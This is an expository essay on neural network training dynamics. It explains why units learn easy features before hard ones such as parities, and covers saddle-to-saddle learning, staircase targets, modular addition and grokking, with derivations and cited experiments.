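An answer is correct as soon as the margin m is above zero, but the push never disappears entirely. It is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. The remaining push explains why the easy signal keeps growing. But because the push weakens as m increases, it explains less well why the signal grows fastest much later, while the network is learning the hard feature.

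Another possibility is that training amplifies the signals about both features together, because they pass through many of the same weights on the way to the last hidden layer. If learning the hard feature makes these weights larger, every signal that passes through them grows too. For example, if each of the four hidden layers amplified its input by an extra 20%, a signal that passed through all four would grow by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, and its variance by a factor of about 4.3. This would explain why signals about irrelevant inputs also grew. It would also explain why units with a large easy signal ended up with a large hard signal, if those units had the largest weights.

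The experiments with different training orders fit this idea reasonably well. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the variance explained by its 16 input patterns showed a similar late inflation, so the effect is not limited to easy features. The inflation also appeared when they trained the easy feature to convergence before adding the hard one, which suggests that learning a second feature contributes to it in addition to the slow growth of the margin.

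A third explanation depends on the rectifier. Suppose that a unit is active only when the easy feature is present, and that it then also responds to the hard feature:

h = E · (1 + q·H),

where E and H are the easy and hard features, each 0 or 1. At first q = 0, so the unit averages 1 when E = 1 and 0 when E = 0, and the easy feature explains a raw variance of 0.25. If q grows to 2, the unit averages 2 when E = 1 and still 0 when E = 0. The raw variance due to the easy feature has risen to 1, although nothing about the unit's direct response to E has changed. The hard feature now explains 0.25. A unit like this would gain a hard signal, show a growing easy signal and continue to carry more easy than hard variance, as most units in the 2024 study did.

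The layer-wide curves make the timing of the growth look clearer than it is. According to the table's rough figures, the largest single-unit values grew about 33-fold between steps 1,000 and 27,000, before accuracy on the hard feature began to improve, and another tenfold by step 42,250. Both periods show about a fourfold increase per 10,000 steps. On a linear axis, such steady exponential growth looks like a sudden acceleration near the end, so some of the apparent burst while the network learned the hard feature may be a continuation of earlier growth. However, the network may have been making progress on the parity before its test accuracy improved, and that progress could also explain the earlier growth.

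A few measurements would help distinguish these explanations. Training a network on the easy feature alone for all 69,000 steps would show how much growth occurs without a hard feature to learn. If shared amplification is responsible, a unit's raw variances should rise together while its shares stay roughly constant. If the rectifier is responsible, a unit's response to the hard feature should depend strongly on whether the easy feature is present.

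## Why do units pick up simple features first?

The easy feature has an advantage because the last hidden layer already carries it before training. The first training step strengthens this signal directly but provides almost no information about which bits make up the parity.

### What units carry before training

A unit with random weights mixes all of its inputs. If the easy bit fills four of 64 input positions, it accounts on average for 4/64, or about 6%, of the variance of a first-layer unit's weighted sum. An observer who saw only one such sum could guess the bit correctly about 60% of the time. The layer as a whole can still carry nearly complete information about the bit. Because the mixture differs from unit to unit, a linear readout can weight the units so that the bit's contributions add up while most of the rest cancels.

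Random weights give the units much less information about the parity. A weighted sum of bits has no parity component. Rectifiers do create products of bits, but a random layer contains small amounts of a huge number of different products, and nothing yet favours the one that the task needs. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that in the untrained network, the 16 patterns of the four bits together explained even more variance than the easy feature did. The units therefore already carried information about the bits that determine the hard feature, but did not yet combine it in the right way.

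Researchers have also found more complex kinds of selectivity in untrained image networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet and showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots. Some units responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirms this for the final hidden layer of a different untrained network, where about a third of the number-selective units preferred images with no dots. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar result for faces in a randomly initialised network.

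Number tuning is less mysterious than it sounds. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity*, it can arise when a unit adds up the activity of other units, some of which respond more as the number of dots grows and some less. Suppose that for d dots one unit computes max(0, d − 5) and another max(0, 5 − d). A unit in the next layer that computes

max(0, 3 − max(0, d − 5) − max(0, 5 − d))

responds most to five dots and not at all to two or fewer, or to eight or more. Random weights supply plenty of rising and falling units, so some of the units that combine them will prefer a number in the middle.

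Whether such units respond to number itself is harder to establish. As Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) note in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, density and area usually vary with number, so a unit that only adds up dark pixels can look number-selective. Jang and colleagues used three sets of dot patterns to guard against such explanations. But in the numerosity-zero study, the preferred numbers of untrained units clustered at the two ends of the range, which suggests that many of these units' responses simply rise or fall with the amount of something in the image. Their average responses also varied more than those of number-selective units in the trained network.

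Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the trained weights but keeps their overall distribution, so a shuffled AlexNet is not quite equivalent to an untrained network. The numerosity-zero study avoids this problem. A similar concern applies to faces, because photographs of them share a layout and a pattern of light and dark, and a random filter may respond to these without responding to faces in any richer sense.

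### The first training step

Calculating what gradient descent does to one rectifier unit shows why the easy signal grows first. If we write each input bit xᵢ as +1 or −1, a parity becomes a product of bits. The unit computes h = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), its outgoing weight is a, and the correct answer y is also +1 or −1.

At the start, the network's outputs are close to zero, so every example pushes the output towards its correct answer with about the same force. Averaged over all inputs, the first step therefore changes the two kinds of weight in proportion to

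change in a ∝ E[y · h],

change in wᵢ ∝ a · E[y · xᵢ · g],

where E is the average and g is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The outgoing weight changes according to how well the unit's response correlates with the target. An incoming weight changes according to how well its input correlates with the target on the inputs where the unit is active.

For the easy feature y = x₁, the average for w₁ is E[x₁ · x₁ · g]. Since x₁ · x₁ is always 1, this equals the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active, which is one half. For any other weight, the average is E[x₁ · xᵢ · g], which is zero. Flipping every bit of an input leaves x₁ · xᵢ unchanged but switches the unit between active and inactive, so the product has the same average over active inputs as over all inputs, which is zero. The gradient therefore picks out only w₁ in every unit, whatever the starting weights.

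Now let the target be the parity y = x₁x₂x₃x₄. In the average for w₁, the two copies of x₁ cancel, which leaves E[x₂x₃x₄ · g]. So the weight of a relevant bit changes only if the unit happens to be active more often for one parity of the other three relevant bits than for the other. For an irrelevant bit such as x₅, the average is E[x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ · g], a correlation with the parity of five bits. Gradient descent distinguishes relevant bits from irrelevant ones only by the difference between these two small numbers.

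Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, worked out this difference for a unit whose weights all start at 1. Such a unit is active when most of the bits are +1, and mathematicians know exactly how a majority vote correlates with every parity. For a parity of k bits among n, with k even, the difference is of order

n^(−(k−1)/2).

The same expression gives the right order of magnitude for a single bit. With n = 64 and ignoring constants, the signal is of order 1 for one bit and 1/512 for four. For 65 bits, an odd number that avoids ties, the exact formula gives a push of magnitude about 0.0008 for each parity bit and 0.00004 for each irrelevant bit, while the push for an easy bit is 0.5.

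A training set gives only an estimate of these averages. With 4,096 examples, as in the 64-unit experiment, the typical error in each estimate is about 0.01. That is small compared with the easy feature's 0.5, but more than ten times the size of the parity signal. Barak and colleagues calculate that finding the relevant bits from this first gradient takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, or about 262,000 for a four-bit parity on 64 bits. The 64-unit network learned the parity from far fewer examples, so later steps must have contributed something that a single unit's first gradient lacks.

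The easy half of the calculation holds for any starting weights, but the parity half depends on the all-ones start. Barak and colleagues leave the more common random starts as an open problem, though their measurements suggest the signal is large enough for them too.

The formulas also show why a small difference between units can grow. For an easy feature, E[y · h] is roughly w₁/2, so the outgoing weight a grows at a rate proportional to w₁, while w₁ grows at a rate proportional to a. Each weight speeds up the growth of the other, so a unit that starts with large weights of the same sign learns the feature faster than other units. This is one reason some units carry much more of the easy signal early in training.

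### Strong modes grow before weak ones

This mutual growth is central to the theory in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), which studies networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function φ. Such a deep linear network can compute only linear functions, but its learning is nonlinear because its output depends on products of weights.

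The theory divides what there is to learn into modes. A mode pairs a pattern over the inputs with a pattern over the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the training data link the two. Saxe and colleagues use examples with living things, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The strongest mode is what all four items have in common, followed by the animal–plant distinction and then the bird–fish and tree–flower distinctions. Up to a common factor, their strengths are √7, √3, 1 and 1. The animal–plant distinction is stronger than the bird–fish distinction because it predicts more properties of more items.

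For each mode, the network's current strength a(t) is the product of a weight into the hidden layer and a weight out of it. If the two start equal, gradient descent gives

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale and is smaller when the learning rate is larger. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

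a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the strength at the start. The time a mode needs to rise from a small value ε to within ε of its final strength is about

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε).

Apart from the logarithm, learning time is inversely related to the mode's strength. If one mode has s = 3 and another has s = 1, and both start at 0.001, the weaker one has reached only 6% of its final value when the stronger one has reached 99%. If both start at one millionth, the weaker one has reached only 0.07% by then. Smaller starting weights thus separate the stages more sharply. This fits what Lampinen and colleagues observed, that smaller starting weights somewhat increased the bias towards the easy feature, although they measured how strongly the layer represented each feature, not how long it took to learn.

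In a network with no hidden layer, all modes reach half their strength at nearly the same time, because there is no second layer of weights to multiply the first. The order of learning in the linear theory therefore depends on depth as well as on the data.

Learning modes one after another can also produce temporary mistakes. In the example with four items, the output for "the salmon can fly" is the sum of three contributions: ¼ from what all items share, ¼ from being an animal, and −½ from being a fish and not a bird. These add up to zero, the correct output. But when the network has learned the first two and not yet the last, its output is ½. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them with false beliefs that young children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones.

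The theory explains little about how networks learn a parity. No single bit correlates with the parity of several random bits, so the parity has no linear mode and a deep linear network would never learn it. For the task with one easy and one hard feature, the theory explains why the network learns the easy feature first, but not when it learns the hard one.

Nor does it assign features to units. In the solution, mode α contributes

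Rⱼα · √aα(t) · vα

to unit j, where vα is the input's position along the mode and the numbers Rⱼα form an arbitrary rotation. The data determine how large each mode is in the layer as a whole. The random starting weights determine how each mode is spread over the units, and nothing in the task favours a solution with one mode per unit. A typical unit carries some of every mode that the network has learned.

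The formula implies that the raw variance due to a mode in unit j is proportional to R²ⱼα · aα. Since aα only grows, no unit loses raw variance about an early feature when the network learns a later one, though the early feature's share of the variance can fall. The 64 units behaved in much the same way. But if the rotation is random, a unit with a large coefficient for one mode is no more likely than others to have a large coefficient for the next. If the link between early easy signal and final hard signal in the 64-unit network is real, it must come from something the linear theory leaves out, such as the rectifier or the additional layers.

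### Units that respond alike and then specialise

Researchers can use student–teacher models to make predictions about individual units. The teacher is a network with fixed weights, and the student is a network that learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Because researchers know which input direction each teacher unit responds to, they can easily measure how much each student unit overlaps with each teacher unit at any point in training.

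Saad and Solla (1995) analysed networks of this kind with one hidden layer, random inputs and an output that sums the hidden units' activations. Early in training, the student units come to respond almost alike, and each overlaps about equally with all the teacher units. The error then stops falling for a long time. During this plateau, small differences from the random initial weights grow until each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit and the error drops again.

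The first-step calculation explains why the student units are alike at first. If two teacher units respond to directions u and v, the best linear approximation to the target points along u + v. The first step pushes every student unit in that direction, so they all pick up the same simple feature, a blend of what the two teacher units compute. The student units must differ from one another to separate this blend, but the force that drives them apart is proportional to how much they already differ, so the plateau lasts longer the more alike they are.

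The early signal changes quite differently here than in the linear theory. If u and v are perpendicular, a student unit that ends up aligned with u loses all of its overlap with v. That overlap was half of what the unit first encoded, but another unit comes to encode it, so the network as a whole loses nothing. An early signal can therefore disappear from a unit because the units have specialized, even when the task still requires that signal.

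The plateau is a stretch of training near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Deep linear networks with small starting weights also pass near a series of saddles, and they learn one or more new modes as they leave each one. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin et al., 2025) extends the idea to a range of two-layer networks with very small starting weights. It divides the units into active ones, which contribute to the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. A dormant unit grows towards the feature that correlates best with the error the active units leave. When one is large enough, it becomes active, the active units adjust to reduce the loss, and the process repeats.

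This is the first-step calculation again, with the remaining error in place of the target. It implies that the network learns the best-correlated feature first, and that later features are learned mostly by units that were dormant until then. In the 64-unit network, however, units with a strong signal for the easy feature acquired the hard one. These results may not conflict, because Lampinen and colleagues used starting weights large enough to preserve the variance of signals from layer to layer, so their units were not dormant in the sense the theory requires. Repeating the single-unit analysis with much smaller starting weights would show whether the pattern changes.

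### How much of a network's behaviour a simple classifier explains

The theories above concern small or simplified networks. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested the order of learning in image classifiers by measuring how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could account for at each stage of training. They did not look at individual units.

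Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the answer of a linear classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues define the performance correlation as

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

I(F; Y) is the information that the network's answer gives about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is the information it still gives once the linear classifier's answer is known. If the network's answer adds no information about the label beyond the linear classifier's, I(F; Y | L) is zero and μ equals I(F; Y).

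They trained networks on four two-class tasks: one split handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, two used small photographs from CIFAR-10, and one used artificial data. Until a network matched the linear classifier's accuracy, μ stayed close to I(F; Y), so a linear classifier could explain almost all of the network's success. After that, the network kept improving while μ levelled off near the linear classifier's own information about the label.

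On one CIFAR-10 task, which separates the first five classes from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label at the end of the linear phase. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The comparison somewhat favors the linear classifier, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and Nakkiran and colleagues chose the one that agreed best with the network. Still, a network could have reached the same accuracy without resembling any linear classifier.

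The pattern extended beyond linear classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network explained nearly all of the large network's success up to some point in training, and the deeper ones did so for longer. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. The six-layer network accounted for 72% of the large network's information at the corresponding point, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

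Nakkiran and colleagues also conclude that the network retains the linear classifier it learned first. The levelling-off of μ supports this only to the extent that the network still makes mistakes. If a network answers every question correctly, its output contains all the information the linear classifier gives about the label, so μ equals I(L; Y) whatever happened earlier. For instance, a linear classifier that is right 75% of the time gives 0.19 bits about a balanced label, and a perfect network would have μ = 0.19 bits even if it had never resembled a linear classifier. μ also depends only on the network's outputs, so the hidden units could have changed completely while the outputs retained the classifier's information.

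### Where simplicity and learning order come apart

In these theories, the order depends on how strongly each feature correlates with the target, and a feature with a short formula can still correlate weakly. A parity is hard to find when its bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each of four independent bits is 1 only 10% of the time, the parity is odd in 76% of the cases where the first bit is 1 and in 24% of those where it is 0. Each bit is then correlated with the parity on its own, and the first training step can find all four.

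Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study inputs that are combinations of patterns, with labels that depend on how many of the relevant patterns are present. The label can even be a parity, provided that each relevant pattern also correlates with it separately. They prove that a two-layer network first learns rough versions of the useful features in its hidden units, then improves them, and finally learns to classify with them. If every pattern is instead present independently half of the time, no efficient algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as gradient descent on batches of examples essentially does, can in general do even slightly better than chance. So whether a feature is easy to learn depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the function that determines the label.

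A network can learn a fine distinction before a broad one. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, the broadest distinction is the strongest mode when the data follow a simple family tree, so the network learns it first. But if birds and fish, for example, have strongly opposed properties, the distinction between them can be stronger than the one between animals and plants, and the network then learns it sooner.

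Whether a network learns simple features first also depends on the learning rule. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, trained linear networks with 32 hidden units on eight items arranged in a hierarchy. They varied how much feedback the hidden units received from the output, and how much the network strengthened connections between units that were active together. Gradient descent learned the levels of the hierarchy one after another, from broad to fine. A rule inspired by predictive coding, in which feedback suppresses the hidden units, learned all but the finest level at about the same time. Both rules eventually reached zero training error, so a method can succeed without learning in stages.

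The order in which a network learns features also does not reliably predict how strongly its units end up representing them, as the ResNets that learned colour before shape showed. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer on one feature at a time, the variance explained by a feature tended to rise even before they began training it to report that feature. They attribute this to the transformer's use of the same weights at every position in a sequence, which means that learning to report one feature also changes how the network processes the inputs that determine another.

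## How does a unit become selective for a harder feature?

At the first training step, a unit gets a strong signal about an easy bit and almost none about which bits make up a parity. It can still come to depend on the parity, either because the weak signal adds up over thousands of steps or because the parity contains an easier feature that the unit already carries and can build on.

### Slow amplification

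As in the first-step calculation, g is 1 when a rectifier unit is active and 0 when it is not. Let S be the set of bits whose parity the network has to learn. For any set of bits T, the average

ĝ(T) = E[g · (product of the bits in T)]

is the Fourier coefficient of g at T. It measures how strongly the unit's activity correlates with the parity of T. The first push on the weight of a relevant bit i is the coefficient for S without i, and the push on the weight of an irrelevant bit j is the coefficient for S with j added. Barak and colleagues say that g has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

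|ĝ(S without i)| ≥ |ĝ(S with j)| + γ

for every relevant bit i and every irrelevant bit j. If the gap is positive, the average push on every relevant weight is stronger than the push on any irrelevant one.

One step on a small batch does not reveal this, because the sampling noise is far larger than the gap. Over many steps, however, the noise partly cancels and the push does not. Barak and colleagues suggest thinking of each weight as a random walk with a slight drift. If the average push is β and the noise in each step is σ, then after t steps the drift has moved the weight by βt and the noise has moved it by about σ√t, both multiplied by the learning rate. The drift catches up with the noise at

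t = (σ/β)².

With batches of 32 examples, σ is about 0.125. If a unit's weights all start at 1 and the task is four-bit parity among 31 bits, β is about 0.0025, so the drift catches up after roughly 2,500 steps. Among 65 bits, β is 0.0008 and catching up takes about 24,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that the push stays the same throughout training, but it changes as the weights move. Barak and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow during training in units that use a sine function instead of a rectifier. However, training slowed down more on larger problems than the scaling on small ones would predict, and they suspect this is because the weights move.

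One experiment tested how widely gradient descent can learn parities by training 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. The networks ranged from single units with unusual nonlinear functions to two-layer networks with 1,000 rectifiers. Every step used newly generated examples, so the networks could not memorise a training set. For every combination of network, problem size, batch size, loss function and type of random initialisation, there was at least one of four learning rates at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps.

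In most of these networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. The evidence points to a signal that grows during training, rather than trial and error that eventually hits on the right bits. Trial and error would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. It would also go faster in wider networks, where each unit would amount to another guess, but training times levelled off as they increased the width, even up to three million units. Runs from the same starting weights took similar amounts of time whichever examples they used, which suggests that the starting weights largely determine how quickly the signal grows.

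A network that consists of a single sine unit,

h = sin(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

shows why accuracy can stay flat while the weights change. Such a unit can compute any parity by itself. With the best choice of b, the size of its correlation with the parity is

(product of |sin wᵢ| over relevant bits) × (product of |cos wⱼ| over irrelevant bits).

Suppose three bits are relevant and the irrelevant weights are close to zero. The correlation between the unit's output and the parity of the relevant bits is 0.001 when the relevant weights are 0.1, 0.11 when they are 0.5, and 0.60 when they are 1. Increasing the weights fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, therefore makes the correlation about 110 times as large. When Barak and colleagues plotted the weights of a sine unit during training, the relevant weights gradually separated from the rest while the loss barely changed. The unit had started to respond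 more selectively to the relevant bits long before its output carried much information about their parity.

They also prove that such a delay occurs in a network that multiplies k weighted sums, where each sum reads its own group of bits and each group contains one relevant bit. If all the weights start at 1, each relevant weight v grows according to

dv/dt = v^(k−1),

so its growth keeps accelerating. Take k = 4 and groups of 100 bits. Accuracy passes 51% when v reaches about 5. By that point, 96% of the time that v needs to grow without limit has already passed.

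### Building on an easier feature

Now let the target be y = x₁ + x₁x₂, where each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The easy part is x₁ and the hard part is the two-bit parity x₁x₂. Consider a rectifier unit with no bias and outgoing weight a, trained with the correlation loss, −y · (network output), which simply rewards agreement with the target. Since x₂ · x₂ = 1, the change in the weight of x₂ is

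change in w₂ ∝ a · E[y · x₂ · g] = a · (E[x₁x₂ · g] + E[x₁ · g]).

The first average is zero, again because flipping every bit leaves x₁x₂ the same but switches the unit from on to off or from off to on. This ignores the rare inputs on which the unit's sum is exactly zero. The remaining average, E[x₁ · g], depends on how much more often the unit is active when x₁ = +1 than when x₁ = −1.

If the unit has no weight on x₁, its activity is unrelated to x₁ and the signal for x₂ is zero. If its only weight is a positive one on x₁, it is active exactly when x₁ = +1, and the signal is ½. For intermediate cases, the signal is half the probability that w₁ is larger than the size of the rest of the unit's sum. The signal is about 0.34 when w₁ equals one standard deviation of the rest, and about 0.04 when w₁ is a tenth as large. A unit that carries the easy feature more strongly therefore gains the weight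 needed for the hard one faster.

Units acquire the weight on x₁ first because x₁ has a signal of about ½ from the start. Once w₂ is positive too, and as long as it is no larger than w₁, a unit that reads only these two bits computes

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) = ½ · (w₁ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₂x₁x₂).

The hard feature contributes w₂²/4 to the raw variance, and the easy feature contributes w₁²/4. As w₂ grows from zero, the unit becomes more selective for x₁x₂ without losing any of its signal about x₁.

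The choice of loss matters less than the bias. With squared error, the signal comes from the network's remaining error. If the network already outputs x₁ correctly, that error is x₁x₂, and the signal for w₂ is E[x₁x₂ · x₂ · g], which again equals E[x₁ · g]. A bias large enough to keep the unit active on every input makes g always 1, so E[x₁ · g] is zero. Other tasks require a bias. Without one, a rectifier gets no initial signal about a parity of three bits, for the same reason that E[x₁x₂ · g] is zero. Barak and colleagues report that some of their networks failed on parities of odd size unless they had biases.

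The easy feature gives no such help if the hard feature is a parity of unrelated bits. For the target y = x₁ + x₂x₃x₄x₅, the same calculation gives

change in w₂ ∝ a · (E[x₁x₂ · g] + E[x₃x₄x₅ · g]).

The first average is zero as before, and the second does not contain x₁. A strong weight on x₁ can even eliminate the signal. If it is larger than all the other weights combined, the unit is active exactly when x₁ = +1, so its activity is unrelated to x₃x₄x₅. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy bit was not one of the four parity bits, so this argument cannot explain why the units with the strongest easy signal later acquired the hard one.

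### Staircases of features

A target can contain a whole series of features, each of which adds one bit to the last. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, call such a target a staircase. They trained a residual network with five layers of 40 units on inputs of 30 bits. One target was the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

and the other was its last term alone, the parity of ten bits. The network learned the terms of the sum in order of size, up to and including the ten-bit parity. With the same settings, it made no progress on the ten-bit parity by itself. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits out of 30, and the staircase spares the network from having to find all ten together.

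They also prove that a simplified network can learn staircases. Its units square their inputs, and the training procedure adjusts one unit at a time. A squaring unit can extend an existing product by one bit, because

(x₁x₂ + x₃)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂x₃.

Here the unit that acquires the harder feature receives the easier one as input from an earlier unit, so a deep network can build on an easy feature without one unit carrying both. The experiments do not show whether one unit carried both features or separate units did, because the published curves track the network's output and not its units.

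In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) ask exactly which targets allow this kind of learning in a network with one hidden layer, when the number of training examples is proportional to the number of input bits. Their condition is that the products in the target can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that has not appeared before. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), summarizing this line of work, explains that a target's leap complexity is the largest number of new bits that any product adds at once, under the ordering that makes this number smallest. A target that meets the condition has a leap of 1.

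| Target | Leap | Learnable with this number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | Yes |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | Yes, for nearly all coefficients |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | No |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | No |
| x₁ + x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 4 | No |

The network fails to learn the third target because a unit receives a signal about x₂ only if it already has some weight on x₃, and vice versa. With very many inputs, both weights start practically at zero and stay there. The second target is more surprising, since the four-bit parity becomes learnable once the individual bits are also part of the target. The qualification about coefficients covers targets with too much symmetry. For example, swapping bits 1 and 2 and also bits 3 and 4 leaves x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged. The network's weights keep the same symmetry, so it cannot learn that x₁ is paired with x₃ rather than x₄.

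Gradient descent may still learn a target marked "no" in the table. Barak and colleagues successfully trained networks on plain parities of three and four bits, but the number of examples needed to find the bits by slow amplification grows much faster than the number of inputs. The staircase speeds up the learning of features that would otherwise emerge slowly.

A network can sometimes learn intermediate steps that the target does not contain. Barak and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of squaring units on four-bit parities. A unit in the first layer can compute a product of two bits, and the second layer can combine these products. If they had trained the first layer alone, its units would have received no signal on average, because no function of only two bits correlates with the parity of four. Training both layers together provided a signal, because the gradient for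 a first-layer unit then depends on how the next layer uses its output. Networks with two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second learned the parity of four of up to 30 input bits within 20,000 steps in all ten runs.

### Units that settle on one frequency

The most detailed recent account of single units acquiring a hard feature comes from modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 rectifiers on this task with p = 23. Each unit has one incoming weight for every number from 0 to 22. It adds the weights for the two inputs, x and y, and applies the rectifier to the sum.

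The weights start out random. One can write any list of 23 weights as a constant plus 11 waves, which complete between 1 and 11 cycles over the list. At the start, all 11 frequencies are present in every unit. By the end of training, each unit's weights closely followed a single wave,

weight for number j = α · cos(ωj + φ), with ω = 2πk/23,

where k is the unit's frequency, α its strength and φ its phase. All 11 frequencies occurred somewhere among the 512 units.

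A wave is useful here because of how two of them add up:

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 · cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

The last factor depends only on the sum x + y. When a nonlinear function such as squaring acts on it, the result contains the wave cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ), which repeats every 23 steps, just as the correct answer does. The other factor depends on the difference between the two numbers, so a single unit gives only a noisy partial answer. The network cancels the noise by combining many units with different frequencies and phases. He and colleagues checked this with 128 idealised units. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and practically zero with all 11.

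They also explain how a unit comes to have one frequency. The outgoing weights contain the same 11 waves, each with its own strength β and phase ψ. For squaring units with small starting weights, each frequency initially follows

dα/dt = 2pαβ · cos D,  dβ/dt = pα² · cos D,  D = 2φ − ψ.

D measures how badly the incoming and outgoing waves match, and training drives it towards zero. Each frequency grows independently of the others in the unit, but it grows faster when its waves are already strong and well matched, so small initial differences become large. For example, if the waves match perfectly at two frequencies and one frequency starts 10% stronger, then by the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the weaker one has grown only tenfold, and the stronger one is 11 times as strong.

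No frequency is easier than another in this task. Because 23 is prime, multiplying every input and answer by a fixed number turns one frequency into another without changing the problem. The random starting weights alone determine which frequency a unit ends up with. The theory is only approximate for rectifiers, where small amounts of other frequencies appear, mostly at multiples of the main one. The experiments with rectifiers still produced nearly pure waves.

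Explanations like this one show that waves can solve the task, or describe the weights as waves from the outset, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that they do not explain why training produces waves. The paper tries to explain this by deriving the main terms of the gradient from the statistics of the training data. It also examines why some units develop a dominant frequency while others fade under weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

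### When selectivity appears relative to accuracy

In Barak and colleagues' plots for parities, progress became visible in the loss only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. Units in the same network also tended to become selective for the relevant bits at different times, so accuracy sometimes rose in several steps.

The delay is shorter on a staircase because learning each term reduces the error by itself. Abbe and colleagues trained a simulated network with 100 hidden units and 100 input bits on a staircase of four terms. The terms appeared in the output one after another, from the single bit to the four-bit product. Each term accounts for a quarter of the target's variance, so learning it removes a quarter of the initial squared error. They did not measure when individual units became selective, but the derivation above implies that a unit's weight on the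 next bit begins to grow as soon as the unit carries the previous feature.

The delay can also mean that a network fits its training set early but does well on new examples only much later, which researchers call delayed generalisation, or grokking. He and colleagues produced it in modular addition by training on 75% of the 529 pairs of numbers, with strong weight decay. At about step 2,200, the network had memorised its training set and was right on about 70% of the remaining pairs. All its correct answers were for pairs it had seen in the opposite order, such as 3 + 8 after 8 + 3. The order makes no difference to its units because they add the weights of the two numbers. The network was wrong on every pair it had not seen in either order.

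Yet a dominant frequency was already emerging in the units at this point, along with a lot of noise at other frequencies. Over the following steps, the dominant frequency grew while weight decay removed the others, and the loss on held-out pairs fell sharply. By about step 10,000, accuracy on those pairs was close to 100%. The units therefore began to specialise before the network generalised, and became much more selective as it did so. Weight decay then slowly removed the remaining noise.

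In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found a later and more abrupt change in networks that learned the parity of three bits out of 40. Each network had 1,000 hidden units and a fixed training set of 1,000 examples. To count the units that mattered, they removed units one by one, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and stopped just before the network's predictions changed. While the network was memorising, its predictions depended on many units. After it generalised, six units were enough to preserve its predictions in three of the five runs, and eight were enough in the other two.

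Until slightly before test accuracy jumped, these few units had about the same average weight size as the rest. Then their weights grew rapidly, while those of most other units shrank. Plots of single units show that the ones with the largest weights during memorisation faded, and previously inactive ones replaced them. This resembles Kunin and colleagues' theory, in which dormant units learn the later features.

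Merrill and colleagues suggest that the small groups work like a lookup table. Three bits have eight possible patterns, and a separate unit could detect each one. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) equals 1 when all three bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. The parity, each single bit and each product of two bits all explain one seventh of this unit's variance. A unit can therefore be essential for computing the parity without being more selective for it than for the individual bits.

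They infer the lookup table from the number of units alone, and they also construct another solution that needs only six units. Their evidence about timing is indirect too, because large weights do not by themselves show what a unit responds to. They also chose the group by its weights at the end of training, so some late growth was to be expected. Comparing it with a random group of the same size does not remove this problem, because they did not choose the random group by its final weights. Tracking how much of each unit's variance the parity explains, before and after the jump, would show more directly when the units become selective.

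## Do the same units take on the hard feature, or do different ones?

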